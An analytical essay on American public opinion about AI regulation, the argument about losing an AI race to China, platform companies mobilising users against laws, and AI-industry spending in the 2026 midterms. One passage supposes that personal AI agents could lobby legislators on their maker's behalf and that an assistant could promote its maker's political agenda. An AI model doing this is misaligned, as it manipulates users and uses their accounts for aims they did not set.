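American households would not pay anything directly if China overtook the United States in AI. Their chatbots would work as well as before and might get cheaper, since Chinese companies give away some of their best models. Any harm would fall on the country as a whole, perhaps as a weaker military or an economy that depended on Chinese technology.

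Most people couldn't tell if America had lost its lead in AI to China. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether China or the United States was more advanced in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Thirty-six per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, 18 per cent thought they were about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Donald Trump correctly says that America is ahead, as the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Yet only 17 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican think so.

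Drivers notice higher fuel prices for themselves, but people have to hear about the risk of losing an AI race from a politician, a campaign or the news. A campaign about that risk could draw on concern that many Americans already have. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 adults rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Concern did not vary with knowledge of AI, so RAND suspects that it comes from how people see China in general.

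In 1957, the satellite Sputnik made Soviet progress visible to everyone. The nearest equivalent in AI came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. But Americans responded largely by downloading DeepSeek's chatbot, which reached the top of both main app stores. Later that year, eight in ten Americans still told Gallup they wanted to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed.

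### The case against falling behind

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether he agreed. He replied that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", but said that losing America's edge would threaten national security.

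Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, have made the same argument. Cruz introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Sacks told the executives who wanted a slowdown that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Five days later, subscribers sued four AI companies and accused them of making a similar agreement.

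Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The country with the best AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. America is ahead, but China is close behind.
3. Rules slow American companies down.
4. China won't slow down to match.
5. So rules could hand the advantage to China.

The strength of the third step depends on the rule. Suppose America has a six-month lead. If a law adds 30 days of testing before each release, the lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there, because every release is late by the same 30 days. If a law slows all development by 10 per cent, America loses about 36 days a year, and the lead lasts five years. A complete halt would end the lead in six months and, if it lasted two and a half years, would leave America two years behind.

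The argument about losing to China is therefore weak against today's disclosure duties, which cost perhaps 0.1 per cent of the largest developers' revenue and cause little delay, but strong against a long pause by one country. Some safety rules may even help protect a lead. The EU, for example, requires developers to guard their most capable models against theft, which makes it harder for a competitor to catch up by stealing one.

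China may also be further behind than the second step implies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, but the sites differ mainly because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and that affects China as a whole.

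On the fourth step, Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China does regulate AI. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments of chatbots offered to the public, though officials mainly look for forbidden political content.

People who fear losing control of AI argue that the country that builds a superhuman system first gains nothing if nobody can control it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over such fears, warned on television that "running the same race with China" could be equally dangerous.

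### What did the pollsters ask?

Polls that mention China or American leadership give very different results, and much of the difference comes from the wording. Support for caution was highest in Fox News (2025), a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Eighty per cent chose careful development. But the question didn't say that America would lose its lead by developing AI carefully, so voters could choose caution and still expect America to stay ahead.

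In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority did, but doesn't give a percentage. In an earlier survey by the same company, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

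In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, light regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. More voters chose light regulation as the bigger risk, but by only ten points.

Politico came closest to asking about a real sacrifice, in a September 2026 poll. Sixty-three per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split on slowing down if it might mean falling behind. In the same poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

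| Poll | Choice or question | For caution | For speed or leadership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks", or "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China" | 80% | 19% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Is light regulation the bigger risk, or strict rules that might let China lead? | 43% | 33% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Majority | Minority |
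| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 22% (not too or not at all) | 43% (extremely or very) |
| Politico, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split | Split |

Pew didn't ask people to choose between leadership and other goals, such as safety, so its poll can't show what they would give up for leadership. Someone can care a great deal about both leadership and safety. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said competing with China was highly important, but that question didn't involve a choice either.

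In the other results, support roughly falls as people are asked to give up more. People readily choose care over speed when they don't have to give up the lead over China. Support is lower when they are told that rules might mean losing that lead, and opinion is about evenly split when the policy is to slow AI development rather than regulate it.

The polls also differed in how many respondents were undecided, with 23 per cent choosing "not sure" in the Napolitan poll and 1 per cent in the Fox News poll. Among people who took a side, 57 per cent in the Napolitan poll and 81 per cent in the Fox News poll favoured caution. Leaving out the undecided narrows the gap between the polls from 37 points to 24.

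Fox News (2026) asked voters a similar question in May of that year without mentioning China. They chose between protecting the public even if it slowed innovation and promoting innovation even if it increased risks. The result was again 80 to 19, which suggests that naming China makes no difference.

But although the totals match, the age pattern reverses. In May, 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over chose protecting the public, compared with 66 per cent of those under 30 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In December, when the question named China, Balara found that older voters were more likely than younger ones to favour speed. This may be because older people care more about American leadership in AI, which Pew found 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over consider extremely or very important, against 26 per cent of those under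 30. Naming China may make older voters favour speed more and younger voters favour it less, but the two questions also differed in other ways, and both polls included fairly few people in each age group.

An experiment could test whether the fear of losing to China reduces support for regulation by asking two random halves of a sample the same question, with China mentioned in only one version. No prominent pollster seems to have done this for rules on AI developers. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) ran a related test in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. It showed 2,000 American adults messages about an arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation with China, not about regulating companies.

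### From 83 per cent to 34 per cent

The nonprofit Fathom designed a survey to find out what people would trade for their preferred AI future. Forbes Tate Partners, a lobbying and public affairs firm, surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes three stages.

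1. People rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI. Child safety came top, with 90 per cent calling it very important.
2. They rated the principles again with a cost attached, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies".
3. They chose between principles that might conflict.

Support changed little when the second stage added a tradeoff. Eighty-six per cent still considered it important to verify that AI is trustworthy even if this slowed innovation, and 87 per cent said the same of accountability. Responses were more evenly split in the third stage, and the closest split Fathom highlights was on American control.

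| First option | Second option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make sure work stays meaningful and secure | Let market forces decide | 66–23 |
| Share decisions about AI more widely | Leave them to companies | 53–35 |
| Build public AI infrastructure | Rely on private companies | 50–37 |
| Coordinate internationally on AGI | Keep full US control over its AI | 49–41 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. When no drawbacks were mentioned, 83 per cent of respondents supported slowing its development until people understand the risks better. Only 47 per cent supported international cooperation to manage a slowdown, and support fell to 34 per cent if America had to give up some control.

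Most of that drop came before any mention of giving up control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36 per cent of them (83 − 47) wanted a slowdown but didn't support international cooperation to manage it. Some may have wanted American companies to slow down on their own, and others may have distrusted foreign governments or international bodies. Mentioning American control lowered support by another 13 points.

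Giving up control is also different from losing to China. A treaty that limited both countries would restrict America's choices without letting China get ahead. Fathom's result is therefore better evidence that Americans don't want foreigners to have a say over their AI than that they would give up safety rules to beat China.

Fathom concludes in its summary that Americans want safeguards, but "not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". The claim about speed is overstated, since 86 per cent backed verification even if it slowed innovation. Fathom's warning about leadership is more persuasive, especially as the heaviest AI users were the most willing to accept less governance in exchange for speed. Those users were slightly more likely than others to be young, male and Republican.

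### Did Trump change Republicans' minds?

Republicans care more about the AI race than Democrats do. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. In Fathom's survey, Republicans were the only group that preferred national control to international coordination on AGI. But most of them still don't oppose domestic regulation. By Swartz's account, more Republicans favour stricter regulation than oppose it, even when the question mentions losing the lead to China. In the Napolitan poll, 48 per cent of Republicans called light regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42 per cent of Democrats.

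Trump might be able to change that. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told randomly chosen people that Trump held either a liberal or a conservative position on an issue. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his.

Polls after Trump's remarks of 13 September don't show a similar shift on AI. *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73 per cent of Republicans prioritised safety and 18 per cent prioritised innovation. In May, 77 per cent of Republicans had told Fox News that regulation should put the public first, even if it slowed innovation. The four-point difference could easily be chance, since each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, and the questions weren't identical. Two weeks after Trump spoke, most Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was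 developing too fast.

Before September, Republicans had, if anything, been moving towards regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53 per cent in the spring to 58 per cent in the summer, though that change could also be chance. These polls make a collapse in Republican support unlikely, but they didn't ask the same question just before and just after Trump's remarks, so they can't rule out a shift of a few points.

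The remarks may have had so little visible effect partly because many Republicans didn't know Trump's position. In the mid-September survey, 42 per cent of them thought he prioritised innovation, 28 per cent thought he prioritised safety, and 30 per cent weren't sure. Their confusion is understandable, because he dismissed the warnings about AI but accepted some regulation, and two weeks later he signed the safety accord with six companies. Although 77 per cent of Republicans approved of him as president, only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent had no opinion on it.

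Officials in his administration have sent mixed signals too. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, asked 750 Republican voters to choose between quotations from two of them. Twelve per cent sided with Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook", and 71 per cent with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to keep things safe. Few people would reject safety in such a question, but the result shows that a Republican can favour oversight without feeling disloyal.

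Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. According to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) groups AI with tariffs and the Iran war as issues on which Trump has taken positions at odds with voters.

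Remarks at a golf tournament are a weak test of how much a president can change public opinion. If Trump campaigned for a year against a particular bill, and most Republican politicians joined him, their voters would hear a much clearer message. He would probably have more success against a pause than against safety standards, because his voters are already divided on a pause. In the Politico poll, 44 per cent of them favoured one, while 40 per cent wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

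### Would an agreement with China remove the objection?

If both countries slowed down equally, America would keep its lead and the fourth step of the argument would fail. Coxon has called for this kind of "mutual slowing" to make AI safer, not to protect America's lead. Americans' support for an agreement seems to depend on whether they picture their country winning the negotiation or giving something up.

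In the ARI survey, 77 per cent of Republicans backed an agreement with China and 9 per cent opposed it. But the question described Trump forcing China to accept American rules, with America setting the global standard. Fathom told its respondents that America would have to cede some control, and 34 per cent supported cooperation. Neither question described a likely treaty, in which the two sides would trade concessions.

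More neutral wording divides the public almost evenly. In the May Fox News poll, 51 per cent wanted America to coordinate AI regulations with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. Republicans are much more willing to cooperate with allies. When Gallup asked about this in 2025, only 19 per cent of them preferred that America work alone. Republicans seem to object to particular partners, and China would be the hardest for them to accept.

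Trump could make an agreement with China easier for Republicans to accept, just as he could turn them against a slowdown. After a summit in September 2026, his administration and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Trump gave no details, while China, in its account, mentioned keeping AI under human control. Bessent added that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

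None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so it doesn't yet answer the objection. But it makes it harder for Trump to argue that China will never agree to anything. No prominent pollster seems to have asked since Shenzhen whether the talks have changed anyone's mind about regulation.

An agreement that froze both countries where they are would preserve America's lead in computing power, which should please voters who worry about China. Beijing might refuse to sign it because of that lead. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an American containment strategy within days of Trump calling it a conspiracy that would benefit China.

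Chinese public opinion may be less of an obstacle. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, although people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Americans would also have to believe that China was complying with the agreement. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but checking what a laboratory was doing with them would be much harder. A credible report of cheating would immediately revive the objection about losing to China and give opponents of regulation a specific event to cite instead of a forecast.

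## Could AI companies turn their users against regulation?

About 65 million Americans use a chatbot every day, and the companies that run them could show all of these users a message about a bill within hours. Drivers who hated the seat-belt interlock in 1974 had to write to Congress themselves, but an AI company could tell its users which bill to oppose, find each user's representative and draft the email.

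*Are We All Amazon Primed?*, by the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020), explains why politicians might fear such a message. Companies usually influence governments by lobbying and donating, or because politicians worry that they will move jobs and investment elsewhere. The largest technology platforms also have "platform power", which comes from consumers both liking them and depending on them. Google and Amazon have both advantages, unlike U.S. Steel, which people depended on but didn't love, or Lego, which they love but can manage without. A politician who threatens the platforms' services can expect opposition from voters, so these companies may get the policies they want without lobbying for them.

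Platform companies lose some of their power when people think as citizens instead of consumers. Uber's arrival in Denmark is the best example. In American cities, Uber presented itself as defending consumer choice against taxi monopolies. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions instead talked about tax evasion by Uber drivers, which they said threatened the welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos about Poul Uberman, an Uber fan whose mother-in-law lived in a nursing home that depended on those taxes. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber pulled out in 2017.

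Angry users also have less influence over regulators than over politicians, because regulators don't face elections. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India, but the telecoms regulator ruled against it in 2016, after complaining that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll". Italy's data protection authority, which is also unelected, blocked ChatGPT over the deputy prime minister's objections.

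Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power is too new to test systematically, and they chose their cases to illustrate the idea. Three campaigns in which companies asked their users for help give a better sense of when it works.

### Emails, blackouts and phone calls

In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a bill to limit the growth of large car-hire companies to about 1 per cent for a year while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app. Customers who tapped it saw either no cars or a 25-minute wait, along with a button for emailing the mayor and city council. Uber counted about 17,000 emails. It also spent heavily on television advertisements. Within a week, the city had dropped the cap and settled for a study.

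Uber's victory lasted three years. In August 2018, after a series of suicides among drivers in financial trouble, New York's city council froze most new hire-car licences. Uber had far more customers in the city by then, but the argument had shifted from waiting times to traffic and drivers' livelihoods.

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) would have let American authorities obtain court orders to block foreign websites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012, volunteers at the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page for 24 hours in protest. Wikipedia's operator reported that 162 million people saw the page and 8 million used its tool for looking up their representatives in Congress. Google linked to a petition from its home page and collected about 7 million signatures. ProPublica, a news organisation, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents of the bill and its Senate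 counterpart in Congress on the day of the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the day after. Congressional leaders shelved both bills that week.

TikTok tried the same thing in March 2024, when the House of Representatives was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The company showed users a warning about a "shutdown", asked for their postcode and gave them a button to call their representative. Calls overwhelmed some offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352–65 the following week. It became law in April.

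| | Uber (2015) | Wikipedia and Google (2012) | TikTok (March 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily habit | Hailing a car | Looking things up | Watching videos |
| Named law | De Blasio's cap | SOPA | The TikTok bill |
| Loss users could picture | 25-minute waits | Blocked websites | No more TikTok |
| Button | Email the mayor | Find your representative or sign a petition | Call your representative |
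| Result | City dropped the cap | Congress shelved the bill | Congress passed the bill |

All three campaigns involved a service people used daily, a named law, an imminent loss and a button to press. In two of them, the companies had to help users imagine the loss, because the cap had not yet made anyone wait and SOPA had not yet blocked anything. TikTok hardly had to exaggerate the loss and had about 170 million American users, but it still lost badly.

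Legislators treated TikTok as a question of national security, which appeals to people as citizens. Many of the people who called Congress were too young to vote. Support for the bill was so broad that an angry adult would have struggled to find a party to punish, which is Arnold's point about traceability. The campaign may have backfired, because some members of Congress saw the calls as proof that a Chinese-owned company could manipulate Americans.

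On 18 January 2025, hours before the ban began, TikTok stopped working in the United States. The company told users in a notice that a law had banned the app and that Donald Trump, who was about to take office, had said he would help. Service returned about half a day later. On his first day as president, Trump ordered officials not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the reprieve until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app in January 2026. The notice probably had little to do with the reprieve, since Trump had opposed the ban for months and had already suggested he would delay it, but it gave him a chance to take credit for bringing TikTok back.

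### Does waiting help the industry?

If companies gain political strength as they gain users, legislators who delay may lose the chance to act. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules are right, and an industry that is becoming powerful enough to stop them.

Policymakers mostly learn about a technology's effects by watching people use it. More use teaches them more, but it also makes the industry bigger. Suppose an industry starts at size 1 and doubles each year, and a legislature knows enough to write a good law once total use has reached 15. That happens in the fourth year (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), when the industry has reached size 8. If the industry grows by 25 per cent a year instead, it happens in the seventh year, when the industry has reached only size 3.8. If any industry above size 6 can block a law, the legislature can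 act in time only in the slower case.

Callander therefore thinks that waiting for better evidence has a political downside, even when the evidence is worth having. He proposes two ways to reduce it. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency now, before it knows what the rules should be, since an agency is better protected from political pressure. The legislature could also keep any one company from gaining everything that makes an interest group strong, for example by separating the businesses with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. Ideally, AI companies would compete in politics as well as in the market, and their lobbying would reveal what they privately know about the technology.

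A bad rule could also last, so the model doesn't imply that legislators should pass a strict law today. Callander warns that early companies may use their influence to get standards that suit their technology, leaving better approaches unexplored.

An industry's size is also an imperfect guide to its political power. Callander argues that this power depends on how many votes the industry can deliver, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Uber lost in 2018 even though it was much bigger than in 2015. AI companies have gained users and money since 2023, but not sympathy. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* cites a March 2026 survey in which 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect and 42 per cent a negative one. So far, delay has left legislators with more public support for regulating AI. That could change if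 people come to depend on AI as much as they depend on their phones.

### What would the button say?

AI companies could mobilize more people than Uber did. About one in 20 people who saw Wikipedia's black page used its lookup tool, and many of those viewers lived outside the United States. If one in 20 of America's 65 million daily chatbot users contacted Congress, its 535 members would receive about 6,000 messages each.

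Personal agents, AI systems that can send email and make purchases for their users, could increase user pressure against regulation. Someone whose agent knows her calendar, contacts and bank account can't quickly replace it, so she would lose more if a law removed it than someone who only uses AI to look things up. Agents could also do the lobbying. A user would only have to agree for her agent to write lawmakers a personal letter about how she uses AI at work.

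The letters might not persuade anyone, though. Legislators pay attention to mail partly because writing it takes effort, and they would soon discount letters that took none. An agent that lobbied for its maker would also risk a scandal that turns consumers against the platform. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies, and Culpepper and Thelen describe how his revelations helped strengthen the EU's data protection law. People might react the same way if they learned that their assistant was promoting its maker's political agenda.

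AI companies also start with less goodwill than the platforms of the 2010s. A 2018 survey cited by Culpepper and Thelen found that 74 per cent of people trusted technology businesses to do what is right, but Quinnipiac's polling suggests that Americans have little trust in the people who lead AI companies. The GPT-4o protests showed that AI users can organise, but those users were protesting against OpenAI. Even among people who use AI almost every day, most want more regulation.

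AI companies also disagree about what regulation they want. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, so it is unlikely to tell Claude's users to oppose a testing bill. If OpenAI campaigned against the bill alone, its rivals could publicly contradict it, and legislators could point out that a leading developer supported the rule. When Google and Wikipedia opposed SOPA, no website of comparable size told its users to support it.

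The biggest obstacle to turning users against regulation is that today's laws don't threaten them with any loss. Culpepper and Thelen concede that consumers have no reason to oppose a regulation that doesn't affect their convenience. Uber could warn customers about a 25-minute wait, but an AI company describing California's SB 53 honestly would have to tell users that the law requires it to publish a document, which few people would press a button to stop.

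A company could write a much better notice about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The notice could name the law and its sponsors, and truthfully say that the text might outlaw the chatbot the user is using. Legislators could still ignore users' messages, as they did with TikTok, but only if most of both parties supported the ban. If Congress were closely divided, a few thousand angry constituents in each district could well decide the vote.

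### What the advertisements said

In the 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry tried to influence regulation by spending on candidates instead of mobilising users. It used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

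Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit at the centre of that network, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the money from being spent on elections.

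Both networks ran advertisements that had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The AI industry also funded an advertisement, quoted by ArcaMax, that commended an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

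In the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores because he co-authored the RAISE Act, an AI law. Its affiliate ran an advertisement that contained no information about the law and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency ICE. CNN's David Wright points out that Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the people behind Leading the Future.

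An advertisement in Kansas came closest to an argument about regulation. In it, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future praises AI and warns that politicians like Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, a race-by-race account of the results (White, 2026). The group objects to who would gain from regulation but doesn't tell voters what they would lose.

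None of the AI-funded advertisements these journalists quote warned that regulation would raise prices, remove a product or delay a new one, and none mentioned losing to China. Some of the hundreds of other campaigns may have, but a consumer cost was clearly not the industry's main theme. Campaigns test their messages before buying airtime, so if voters had responded to the idea that AI rules would cost them money, the groups would probably have used it widely. This is only indirect evidence, because super PACs often choose whatever message will help a candidate win, even if it is unrelated to their cause.

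The industry also paid for persuasion outside election advertising. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to share articles favourable to AI companies, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't disclose payment.

Candidates blamed everyday costs on AI rather than on its regulation. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, and both parties were running them, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies used advertisements about holding technology companies to account. The most common theme linked those companies and their data centres to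 the cost of living or to corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and has reason to exaggerate the effect of such messages, but the advertisements are easy to check.

### How the candidates fared

Both networks' records looked strong in the summer. An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and two primaries were still to come. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's.

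Win rates like these are a poor measure of influence, because a group can support candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

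| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores by Leading the Future, and about $15 million for him by Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4 million to $5 million for Republican Darline Graham, linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary, by Public First | Marques lost in November |
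| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary by Leading the Future, then $612,000 against her by a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans, by Public First | Evans lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Republican Roger Marshall | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary, by Public First | Ricketts won |

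Leading the Future may have punished one author of an AI law in the New York primary, but it didn't replace him with an opponent of such laws. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also cautions against concluding that future candidates will avoid the subject.

In November, Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of which network had supported them. Democrats won control of Congress against an unpopular president's party, so AI money probably had little influence on most of these results. The largest reported losses are also weak evidence about AI. By the morning after the election, White had counted $74.7 million that crypto and AI groups had spent on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of it was crypto money spent on a single Ohio Senate race.

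There is better evidence that a connection with AI could hurt a candidate. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline", and Democrats attacked Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win, though the effect of that anger is hard to separate from everything else that was hurting Republicans.

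Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, which it could spend telling consumers what regulation would cost them if a law ever gave it grounds to. Bradley Tusk helped Uber defeat de Blasio's cap, but his firm, Tusk Ventures, told AI companies in June that donations and attack ads would not be nearly enough to stop new rules. It suggested that they instead promote rules their own products already meet, ideally ones that no competitor can.
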